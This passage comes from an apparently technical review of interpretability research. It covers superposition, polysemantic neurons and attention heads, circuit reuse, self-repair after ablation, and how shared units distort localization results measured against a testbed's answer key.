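(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

and the ReLU removes the negative ones. A small negative bias reduces the two false readings of 0.31, but it also weakens the true one. The trained networks compensated with longer directions. Interference is much worse when features 1 and 3 are active together. Each of them then reads as 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, reads as 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62.

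Sparsity makes interference tolerable because features are rarely active together. If each of the five features is active 5 per cent of the time, two or more are active on only 2.3 per cent of inputs, compared with 81 per cent if each is active half the time. In the sparse case, a pentagon with directions of length 1 and no bias has an expected squared error of about 0.02, compared with about 0.05 for giving two features their own dimensions and dropping the other three.

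With dense inputs, two dedicated dimensions do better than the same pentagon. If every feature is always active, four other features disturb every reading, and the ReLU has little to remove because the correct readings are almost all positive. Even with a bias that corrects the average, the pentagon has an error of roughly 0.5, compared with 0.25 for two dedicated dimensions. Shorter directions would close this gap if the features were equally important. When importance varies, however, it is best to keep the most important features intact, which is why the network in the experiment gave them orthogonal directions.

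Elhage and colleagues explain the general pattern by splitting the loss according to how many features are active. Inputs with k active features contribute in proportion to (1 − S)ᵏSⁿ⁻ᵏ, so as S approaches 1, nearly all the loss comes from inputs with one active feature or none. On inputs with one active feature, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds no loss. A network without the ReLU can't remove this interference and never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

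The vector h in this model has no activation function, so it has no neurons. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues applied a ReLU to h as well and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. With dense features, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became sparser, neurons began to represent several, and some networks had both kinds of neuron. Whether a one-feature-per-neuron answer key fits a layer can therefore depend on the data, even when the architecture stays the same. A weakness of this version is that the added ReLU doesn't help with the task, and the networks bypassed it where possible.

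The data also affect which features share directions. In the toy models, features that tended to occur together had nearly orthogonal directions where space allowed, while features that rarely occurred together were more likely to interfere. Elhage and colleagues suggest that researchers might therefore be able to ignore superposition when they study a narrow set of inputs. That would make localization on a single task easier, but it also risks missing other features that share a component with the function under study, since those would be the least likely to appear in the test.

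Elhage and colleagues think superposition probably occurs in real networks, but they are much less confident that the geometric shapes do. Later work has made the mathematics of feature storage more rigorous. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by representing red, green and blue as three evenly spaced directions in a plane. A dark red (⅓, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, ⅔, ⅔) then have the same position, so no decoder can distinguish them. If every colour uses at most two of the primaries, each has a unique position.

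Ivanitskiy and colleagues then prove how many features can be active at once if each is either on or off and the network only has to identify the active ones. With n features, m neurons and suitable directions, ReLU(WᵀWx + b) succeeds with high probability when the average number of active features is at most on the order of m/log n. If it must succeed for every possible combination of active features, the limit is on the order of √m. With 10,000 neurons and a million features, and ignoring constant factors, these limits are about 700 and 100 active features. Both results assume well-chosen directions, which training a language model may not find.

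### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough dimensions for all its features. In the simplest case, shown in the third row of the table, two orthogonal features lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates the features completely. The activation function creates some pressure during training to align features with neurons. This pressure is weaker for sparse features, because mixing two of them in one neuron does harm mostly when both are active, which is rare.

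Neurons can also appear to mix features because the computation requires a combination. Suppose an MLP block has to multiply two numbers, x and y. It can use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4

and approximate each square with several ReLU neurons. For x = 5 and y = 3, this gives (64 − 4)/4 = 15. Some of the neurons respond when x + y is large. A researcher who varies one input at a time will find that these neurons respond to x and also to y, and may call them polysemantic. But the layer represents only two numbers, and each neuron has a single job. Whether these neurons count as polysemantic depends on whether the researcher treats x or x + y as the feature.

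Superposition, as Shi and colleagues define it, applies only to features that a network represents as directions, but networks can also encode features in other ways. Two neurons that are each on or off can label four categories as (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each neuron is on for two of the four, so it looks polysemantic if the categories are unrelated. But the categories don't have directions of their own, because the fourth label is the sum of the second and third. Twenty such neurons could label over a million categories. Barez and colleagues conclude that treating features as directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they cite several representations that it doesn't describe well.

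Chance can also put two features in one neuron, even in a network with enough neurons to give every feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on this effect, called incidental polysemanticity. A network's weights are random before training, so several features may happen to start closest to the same neuron. Regularization that favours sparse activations, or noise during training, can then preserve this arrangement. If each of 100 features settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

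In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) note that polysemanticity can also arise when noise such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, leads a network to encode features redundantly across neurons. Their measurements suggest that dropout reduces superposition, so a network could become more polysemantic even as its superposition decreases.

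Finally, a neuron may represent one concept that the observer doesn't recognise. Ivanitskiy and colleagues describe famous experiments that found a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human brain. The same neuron also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, which they take as evidence that a neuron can represent several concepts. However, both actors starred in the sitcom *Friends*, so the neuron might have represented the show. An observer who had never heard of the show would see two unrelated faces. This problem may be harder to detect in language models, because some of the concepts they use may have no human name.

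These causes matter partly because researchers don't know whether superposition is responsible for most polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues find that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model, and Barez and colleagues still describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Finding interpretable directions doesn't show that superposition is present, because the methods that find them can also succeed without it.

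Bereska and colleagues tried to measure superposition directly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's activations into features and computed each feature's share p of the total activation. They defined the effective number of features as the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p log p), so four equally active features count as four. They then divided this number by the number of neurons to get the degree of superposition. In toy models, the result had a correlation of 0.94 with a measure based on the weights. Its accuracy in real networks depends on whether the autoencoder has found the right features.

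Bereska and colleagues found that compressing networks that had learned algorithmic tasks did not seem to create superposition, and the effective number of features never exceeded the number of neurons. They think this is probably because the inputs aren't sparse. If so, the small number of features in InterpBench's models isn't the only obstacle to superposition. Making a testbed model smaller wouldn't be enough to produce it, so the builders would need a task in which most features are absent most of the time.

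### Storing features and computing with them

Suppose the residual stream stores a thousand features in a hundred dimensions, and each neuron in the next MLP block reads one feature, computes something from it and writes the result back. The stream is in superposition, but each computation still has its own neuron, which could be correctly listed in an answer key. Computing in superposition is a bigger problem for localization because the layer computes more features than it could with separate neurons for each, so the new features share neurons.

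Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition by training networks to compute absolute values. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a network needs two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons, and a trained network with three features and six neurons dedicated two neurons to each feature. They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features without sharing. When the features were sparse enough, these networks used superposition to handle more features than they had neurons.

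*Toy Models of Superposition* traces how two neurons help compute |a| and |b| in a network with a small amount of superposition. With the paper's illustrative weights, the first neuron receives 2a − ½b. It sends half its activation to the output for |a| and twice its activation to the output for |b|. If a = 1 and b = 0, its activation is 2, so it adds 1 to the output for |a|, which is correct, and 4 to the output for |b|, which should be 0. If a = 0 and b = −1, its activation is ½, so it adds the correct 1 to the output for |b| and only ¼ to the output for |a|. Feature a therefore interferes with b much more than b interferes with a. A second neuron corrects the larger error by pushing the output for |b| below zero whenever a would raise it, and the final ReLU then sets that output to zero. Calling either neuron the place where the network computes |b| would be misleading, because the first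 also computes part of |a| and the second corrects an error that exists only because the first is shared.

Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a more extreme example, which Shi and colleagues describe. The task is to compute, for every pair of yes/no features, whether both are true. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only when at least two of its features are true. A later layer computes whether two features A and B are both true by averaging all the neurons that receive both.

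Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and each neuron receives each feature with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons receive both A and B. If only A and B are true, each of these neurons has an activation of 1, so their average is 1. If only A is true, the average is 0. If A and another feature D are true but B isn't, the average is about 0.1, because about a tenth of the 100 neurons also receive D. A threshold of one half gives the right answer in all three cases. There are 499,500 pairs of features and only 10,000 neurons, and each neuron contributes to about 4,950 pairs. No single neuron computes "A and B", and removing one of the 100 would lower the average only from 1 to 0.99 when both are true.

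The mathematical guarantee for this design applies to very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the width in the theorem includes a factor of about 25 billion. They also report a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) that computing can require much more width than storing. Storing K sparse yes/no features takes a width of the order of log K, but a single design that can compute any given list of K such pairs needs at least the order of √(K log K), assuming a fixed number of layers and limited precision. This bound doesn't apply to a network that specialises in one list.

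A design like this shows what is possible, but a network may not learn it in training. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that had to compute ReLU(x) for 100 features. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that this network had lower error than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the architecture had accidentally added a linear mixture of the inputs to the task, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixture.

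Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the task without the mixture. With squared error, it again handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they instead penalized the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors much more heavily, the network spread its errors evenly. Each feature now used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features. To check that these groups of neurons produced the outputs, they moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons. The strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

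This is good evidence for computation in superposition in that small network. It also shows that sharing depends on the training objective, even when the task and the number of neurons stay the same. We therefore can't safely infer from the number of features alone that a language model computes in superposition.

Detecting the result of a computation is also limited evidence that a model learned that computation or uses it. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random one-layer networks already allow a linear readout of whether both features in any pair are true. A probe could therefore find "A and B" in a layer that never learned to compute it, even if later layers never use it. To claim that a model computes a function in a set of neurons, researchers need to intervene on those neurons and observe the effect on the model's behaviour.

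### Extending the definitions to attention heads

An attention head is polysemantic if it performs unrelated functions on different inputs, and one function can be distributed across several heads. But a neuron's activation is a single number, whereas a head works with vectors of, say, 64 dimensions, so the head can represent up to 64 features in orthogonal directions without interference. Finding several unrelated features in a head's output is therefore much weaker evidence of superposition than finding them in one neuron, because superposition within the head would require more than 64 features. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, so it would be surprising to find only one feature in it.

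An attention head is limited by having only one set of attention weights for each position in the text, which add up to 1. If it gives half its weight to the previous token and half to the first token, it copies the average of the information from the two. It can't copy one feature entirely from the previous token and another entirely from the first, unless the matrix V ignores the unwanted feature at each of those positions. With superposition across heads, a layer would perform more attention operations than it has heads. One operation could then involve several heads, each of which also takes part in others.

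A model's behaviour sometimes doesn't determine which attention head carries out a function. A layer adds its heads' outputs together, so if two heads have the same attention weights, their combined output depends only on the sum O₁V₁ + O₂V₂, where V determines what a head copies and O determines what it writes. Computation could move from one head to the other, within the limits of their dimensions, without changing the model's behaviour. An answer key that named only one of them would reflect how the builders divided the sum. When the attention weights differ, the heads are no longer interchangeable in this way, and it becomes more meaningful to ask which one carries out a function.

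## What neurons and attention heads do in trained models

Ordinary training does not separate functions the way testbed builders do. Researchers have found many neurons and attention heads that each serve several functions, and groups of heads that do the same job, but also neurons with a single clear role. Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2, a family of language models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It is less clear how much of it applies to larger models.

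### Neurons that respond to several things

Early measurements relied on people reading text. Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, looked at the passages that most strongly activated individual neurons in a small language model and found an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns per neuron. A neuron's patterns may be related, though. For example, a neuron that responds to football scores and to the names of football clubs has two patterns, but both are arguably about the same subject.

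*Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills et al., 2023) used GPT-4 to automate the interpretation of neurons. GPT-4 was given passages with one neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Using only this explanation, it then predicted the neuron's activations on text. The explanation's score measures how closely the predictions match the real activations. Of the about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, only 5,203 (1.7 per cent) had an explanation that captured more than half the variance in the neuron's activations.

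Some of the other 98 per cent may not be polysemantic, because a neuron with one role can score worse than a neuron with two. Suppose a neuron is on for French text and for mentions of rain, each of which makes up 1 per cent of tokens, and the explanation mentions only French. The squared correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.98/(2 × 0.99), or about 0.49. Now suppose another neuron is on only for rivers that form a border, again 1 per cent of tokens, but its explanation is "rivers", which is too broad and covers 4 per cent. The squared correlation is then 0.96/(4 × 0.99), or about 0.24, which is about half the first neuron's score.

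A score can also be low because GPT-4 makes poor predictions from a good explanation, or because the neuron represents something with no short name. But the explanation "French text or rain" would give the first neuron a perfect score. The scores therefore measure how well a short description predicts a neuron's activations, which is only loosely related to how many roles the neuron has.

Sparse probing starts from a known property rather than a neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to detect properties such as "this text is in French", but allowed each probe to use only a few neurons. If a probe using one neuron does as well as one using a hundred, the property may have a dedicated neuron. If the probe keeps improving as it gets more neurons, the information is probably spread out. The study covered seven Pythia models with 70 million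 to 6.9 billion parameters.

Probing experiments have found many polysemantic neurons, along with small combinations of them that pick out a concept cleanly. For example, if one neuron responds to French and rain, and another responds to French and recipes, then both will be active at once mainly on French text. This is evidence that each neuron serves several concepts and each concept needs several neurons. As with any probe, though, it shows what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

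In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) examined the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. They made 500 pictures of simple shapes and, for each of 24,576 units, counted the shapes, colours and positions in the 30 pictures that activated it most. One unit in block 16 responded most strongly to circles, squares and the colour pink, and one in block 18 to pink and black shapes.

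Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues take units in CLIP that respond to two colours as proof of superposition, but the evidence is weaker than that. They recorded the output of the second matrix in each MLP block, which has no nonlinearity after it. These units are therefore coordinates of what the block writes to the residual stream, and there is much less reason to expect one feature per coordinate than one feature per neuron. Even if the units were neurons, responding to two colours would only show polysemanticity, which can have causes other than superposition. The researchers also looked for a correlation between shared units and confusion between features in CLIP's output, and describe the one they found as weak.

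### Neurons with one role

Researchers found neurons with a clear role before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 by Karpathy and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, who inspected recurrent networks by hand and found individual neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets or negation. Nobody had trained the networks to represent these things separately. But the researchers were looking for interpretable neurons, so we can't tell from their examples how common such neurons are.

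Sparse probing gives a better idea of where to expect neurons dedicated to single features. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the Pythia models that detect French, and more generally, the middle layers seem to have dedicated neurons for high-level properties of the context. Early layers more often represented features through combinations of polysemantic neurons. A testbed that assigns each function to one neuron might therefore be a fair model of some layers of a network and a poor model of others.

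Another test is whether the same neurons appear when someone trains the network again. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. Between 1 and 5 per cent of neurons had a counterpart in the other models that was active on the same inputs, and these neurons usually had a clear interpretation. The random starting weights can't easily explain a role that appears in all five models, so the data or the architecture probably favours giving that role its own neuron.

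The remaining 95 per cent or more aren't necessarily polysemantic. This method would find no match if one network represented a feature with one neuron and the other represented it with three. The share of neurons that did match is similar to the 1.7 per cent with good explanations, but this could be a coincidence because the two studies measured different things in different models.

### Attention heads with several behaviours

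Researchers usually name an attention head after what it does in one task, but several studies have found that the name describes only part of the head's behaviour. An early example is a head in the second layer of a four-layer transformer without MLP blocks. Researchers sampled 5,000 prompts from the model's training data, a mix of web text and code, and sorted about 5 million of the head's attention patterns.

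The head most often attended to the last few tokens. It could also act as an induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. If A came before B earlier in the text, the head attends to that B when A appears again. In code, it sometimes attended from one line's indentation to an earlier line with a deeper indentation. To find out whether the model relied on these behaviours, the researchers built prompts for each one and forced the head to attend only to the start of the text at the relevant position.

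| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% |
| Deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% |
| Previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% |

In the last row, the average probability of the correct token also fell from 0.87 to 0.40. These results are stronger evidence than a list of attention patterns, because they show that the model depends on all three behaviours. But the list of behaviours is probably incomplete, because the researchers could not classify about 87 per cent of the patterns for two common kinds of line break.

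*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to split the output of attention layers into features, then examined all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). It estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles. About 9 per cent were plausibly monosemantic.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The researchers looked only at the ten features most closely associated with each head, so a head that appeared to have one role might have others further down the list. They therefore don't claim to have proved that any head is monosemantic. The opposite error is also possible, because a sparse autoencoder can split one behaviour into many features. A head that copies whatever token it attends to would need a separate feature for each kind of token, and might appear to have many roles. The researchers judged by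 eye which features were related.

The best evidence from a more recent model is a set of case studies on Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial language model from 2024. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for viewing an attention head's behaviour across a broad sample of text. They used it to revisit a head from earlier work that helps compute the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. They found that the head also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

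Different tokens can produce similar activations inside a head, so what appear to be three behaviours could be one. Luger and colleagues checked this with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries and keys, which together determine where it attends, and in its outputs. This makes the researchers fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. Their description of the individual behaviours was still incomplete. When they varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that their earlier analysis had not suggested.

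A second head gave the opposite result. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the ordinary passages that activated it most contained such a question. In these passages, it seemed to pick out whatever content the model was about to repeat. The features it matched in different contexts were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream, but the head's weights mapped them close together. Luger and colleagues therefore think the head is monosemantic, with a broader role than selecting multiple-choice answers, though they aren't fully convinced.

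A third head shows why it can be hard to tell from the text alone whether a head's behaviours are related. In 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country when one did not, the country's name attended most to the foreign city 98 per cent of the time. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. For example, in a passage about Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended with a weight of 0.87 to an apparently irrelevant "a", where an earlier head had written information about Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Someone who looked only at the tokens would probably have counted this as an unrelated behaviour.

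Luger and colleagues chose these heads because they seemed interesting, so the examples give no estimate of how common polysemantic heads are in Claude Haiku 3.5. They do show that testing a head on one task can miss its other roles or make a broad role look narrow.

### One head used in several tasks

A head can take part in two tasks without being polysemantic if it does the same thing in both. The best-known example involves indirect object identification (IOI), the task behind InterpBench's hand-written circuit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads reduce later heads' attention to that name, and name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

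In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared IOI with a task about coloured objects. The prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model must give the colour of the pencil. They looked for the circuits in GPT-2 medium using path patching, an interchange intervention in which the change reaches only chosen later components and other attention heads keep their original activations. They worked backwards from the output to find which heads influence the answer directly and which act through other heads.

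Of the 32 heads that belonged to at least one of the circuits, 25 belonged to both. The differences between the circuits imply that one had 29 heads and the other 28. Two random selections of these sizes would share about two of the model's 384 heads. Both tasks require the model to find a repeated word and copy one of several options, although they look different. The copying heads use the repetition to determine what to ignore in IOI and where to look in the colour task.

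Some pairs of tasks share fewer components. The circuit for completing a year with a later one shared only 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared 4 of its 16 components with the other two tasks, and all 4 were among its seven copying heads. Merullo and colleagues warn that such percentages depend on the threshold for including a component, and there is no agreed way to set it.

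A copying head has two functions if we describe it as copying names and copying colours, but only one if we describe it as copying whatever token it attends to. An experiment on the unused parts of the colour circuit supports the more general description. GPT-2 medium chose the right colour only 49.6 per cent of the time. Three S-inhibition heads were active but divided their attention among the colours, so they gave no useful signal. A fourth head, which lowers the probability of whatever it attends to, mostly attended to the first token in the prompt.

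Merullo and colleagues forced all four heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. This is not very surprising, since they had to specify which colours were wrong. Their test of changing only the three inhibition heads is more informative. It raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent and made the copying heads attend less to the wrong colours, as happens with names in IOI. The connection between the two kinds of head therefore seems to work for both tasks, even though the model does not use it well for colours.

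Induction heads normally help predict the next token in a repeated sequence, but in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, later heads use their output as a signal of where the repeated name first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how this happens, so it is unclear whether the induction heads do two different things or produce one signal that later heads use in two ways.

### Several heads doing one job

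The IOI circuit is also the clearest example of one function being spread across several heads. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven groups of several heads each. Three name movers do most of the final copying, and four S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. Two kinds of heads supply the position of the repeated name. One kind attends to the name's first occurrence, and the other, the induction heads, attends to the token after it.

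InterpBench's IOI model assigns each step to one layer. In GPT-2 small, the name movers are in layers 9 and 10 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, so an answer key with one layer per step would not fit the circuit the testbed is based on. Two other heads counteract the name movers by lowering the probability of the names they attend to, so GPT-2 small's final preference for the right name is the net effect of both kinds of head.

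Wang and colleagues measured this preference as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores from which a model computes probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time. They ablated all three name movers at once, replacing each activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, had begun to copy the name instead.

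The eight most important backup heads did not all behave the same way before the ablation. Four acted much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, one favoured the repeated name's first occurrence, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. So the heads can all do the copying when the main name movers are missing, but they seem to have different roles in the intact model.

Heads that look redundant on one task may therefore not be redundant in general. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfect copies, and that the heads more likely appear redundant because the test uses a narrow set of inputs. Researchers who surveyed GPT-2 small with sparse autoencoders formed a similar hypothesis about two induction heads in the same layer. One seems to continue a sequence only after a match of several tokens, while the other does so after a shorter match. A test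 in which every sequence has a long match would not distinguish them.

MLP blocks also showed signs of redundancy. Removing any single block except the first left the model good at the task, but removing all the blocks after the first made it fail.

Even the 26 heads don't seem to be the whole circuit. Keeping them and ablating all other heads preserved 87 per cent of the logit difference. But if the circuit were complete, removing some of its heads would have the same effect whether or not the rest of the model was intact. Wang and colleagues searched for exceptions and found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Evidently, something outside the circuit could help when those heads were missing.

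A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the name movers, came even closer to the model's performance, with a logit difference off by 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. But it did much worse than the full circuit when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups of them. A circuit can therefore score better on faithfulness even though it omits some of the components that can carry out a function in the model.

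### Repair after ablation

Self-repair is the tendency of later components to compensate when someone ablates an earlier one, as the backup name movers do. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 does this because it was trained with dropout, which might make a network less dependent on any particular part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute.

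McGrath and colleagues gave the model prompts that required it to recall facts, such as the sport a player is known for. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and all later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation might also disrupt later layers.

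In their examples, ablating one attention layer caused a later one, layer 20, to contribute more to the answer. Most other attention layers hardly changed. Some MLP layers that had been lowering the logit of the preferred answer also became less active. These results don't show whether layer 20 replaced everything the ablated layer did or restored only the answer's logit.

These experiments used a narrow set of prompts and removed whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at individual heads and ordinary text. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data, and they found self-repair in models of several sizes and families. Their measure is

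self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after resample ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit. If removing that contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Self-repair was common in later layers but incomplete and very uneven. Even for the same head, it could vary greatly from one token to another. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. Researchers therefore could not correct an ablation score with a simple rule, such as assuming that later layers always restore 70 per cent of the loss.

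Some of the repair happened when there was no later head or MLP block to provide it. The reason is that transformers rescale the residual stream before producing the output, dividing it by a number S that is proportional to its length as a vector. If ablating a head in the last layer changes S to S′, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Ablating a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream usually reduces the stream's norm. The normalization scale then falls from S to S′, which enlarges everything that remains. With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. Rescaling has offset 0.29 of the 0.5 lost, without any other component taking over the head's function.

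Rushing and Nanda measured this effect by keeping the outputs of all later components fixed and letting only the rescaling change. They estimate that it accounts for possibly 30 per cent of self-repair. The effect also depends on the kind of ablation. Among the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effects, S was larger than S′ on 91 per cent with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation.

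Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally oppose a prediction. Suppose an earlier head adds 2 to a token's logit and a later component subtracts 1 in response. If we ablate the first head, the later component no longer subtracts 1, so the logit falls by 1 instead of 2. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons, which vary between prompts, do this in MLP layers. They also cite McDougall and colleagues, who partly explain the backup behaviour in IOI in the same way. Some heads lower the probability of tokens that earlier components already predict, and this effect weakens when the name movers are ablated.

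Self-repair doesn't by itself show that a function is spread over several components. Backup heads that start copying the name are good evidence that it is, but rescaling or a component that stops opposing a prediction is not. In all three cases, the ablation score underestimates how much the ablated head contributed in the intact model.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most studies that searched models systematically used small ones. The evidence on larger models comes mainly from selected examples or covers only certain properties.

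| Evidence | Largest model | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of every head | GPT-2 small | 124 million parameters |
| Full comparison of circuits for two tasks | GPT-2 medium | 355 million |
| Explanation scores for every neuron | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion |
| Sparse probing for chosen properties | Pythia | 6.9 billion |
| Self-repair after ablating a layer | Chinchilla family | 7 billion |
| Case studies of single heads | Claude Haiku 3.5 | not published |

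None of these studies estimates how common sharing or spreading is in the largest current models, and we can't assume that the trend in small models continues. Merullo and colleagues made a preliminary comparison of IOI and the colour task in larger versions of GPT-2, looking only at heads that directly influence the output. Five of the ten most important heads were the same for both tasks in GPT-2 Large, but none were in GPT-2 XL.

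Five of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL did the same kind of work on the colour task, four by copying and one by lowering the probability of the token it attended to, though they weren't among the ten most important heads there. Larger models therefore seem to have more heads capable of the same job and to rely on different ones in different tasks, rather than keeping separate heads for each task. If so, their circuits would overlap less, but each function would be spread over more heads, and an answer key with one head per function would not become more realistic as models grow.

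The evidence for spreading across heads also has an important gap, because a researcher can understand what each name mover in GPT-2 small does by looking at that head alone. With superposition across heads, a function might be visible only in the heads' combined output. Luger and colleagues suspect that this happens but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model.

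## What shared units do to a localization result

A typical localization experiment ablates one component at a time and measures the effect on one task. This works well if each component has one function. To see what happens otherwise, we can start with layers small enough to calculate every effect by hand.

### Three layers with two neurons

Suppose a layer of two neurons computes several functions and represents each result along its own direction, a vector of length 1. When only one function is active and its result is 1, the activations h, which may be negative, equal that function's direction. A later component reads the result of the function with direction u as ReLU(u · h).

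In the planted layer, function A has the direction (1, 0) and function B has (0, 1). When only A is active, the readings are 1 for A and 0 for B. Zero-ablating neuron 1 turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), so A's reading falls to 0. The same ablation changes nothing when only B is active. Ablating neuron 2 reduces B's reading to 0 and leaves A's unchanged.

In the rotated layer, A has the direction (0.71, 0.71) and B has (0.71, −0.71). The two are still orthogonal, but they lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Ablating either neuron therefore halves the reading of whichever function is active. For example, if A is active and we ablate neuron 1, the activations become (0, 0.71) and A's reading falls to 0.5. Ablating neuron 2 also prevents later components from telling A from B, because the activations become (0.71, 0) whichever function is active, and both readings are 0.5.

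We can still remove function A alone from the rotated layer by projecting out its direction a, which means replacing h with h − (a · h)a. This leaves nothing when A is active. When B is active, a · h is zero, so B's reading stays at 1.

The superposed layer has three functions, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.866) and C = (−0.5, −0.866). In the intact layer, the ReLU removes all interference as long as only one function is active. Ablating neuron 1 destroys A, but it also changes B's activations to (0, 0.866), which gives B a reading of 0.75. Ablating neuron 2 doesn't affect A, but it leaves activations of (−0.5, 0) for both B and C, so both have a reading of 0.25 when either one is active.

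| Layer | Function | Loss from ablating neuron 1 | Loss from ablating neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | A | 100% | 0% |
| Planted | B | 0% | 100% |
| Rotated | A or B | 50% | 50% |
| Superposed | A | 100% | 0% |
| Superposed | B or C | 25% | 75% |

Projecting out a direction no longer helps in the superposed layer. If we project out B's direction while A is active, the activations become (0.75, 0.433) and A loses 25 per cent of its reading. C loses the same amount.

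These losses arise because projecting out a direction d removes the share (u · d)² of the reading of a function with direction u. Ablating a neuron is the special case where d is that neuron's axis. To remove B without reducing A or C, d would have to be orthogonal to both, which is impossible in two dimensions. For every function, the losses from ablating each neuron separately add up to 100 per cent, because the squared entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1.

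### Which errors edge AUROC detects

Suppose the superposed layer also has eight idle neurons, and an answer key lists the neurons that each function uses. Each neuron has one connection to the readout, so a score for a neuron is also a score for its connection.

A tester who studies only A finds that neuron 1 alone accounts for the whole function. The edge AUROC is 1, and the result is correct for A. But if the tester then deletes neuron 1 to remove A from the model, B and C each lose a quarter of their readings. Edge AUROC can't measure this damage, because the key for A doesn't cover B or C.

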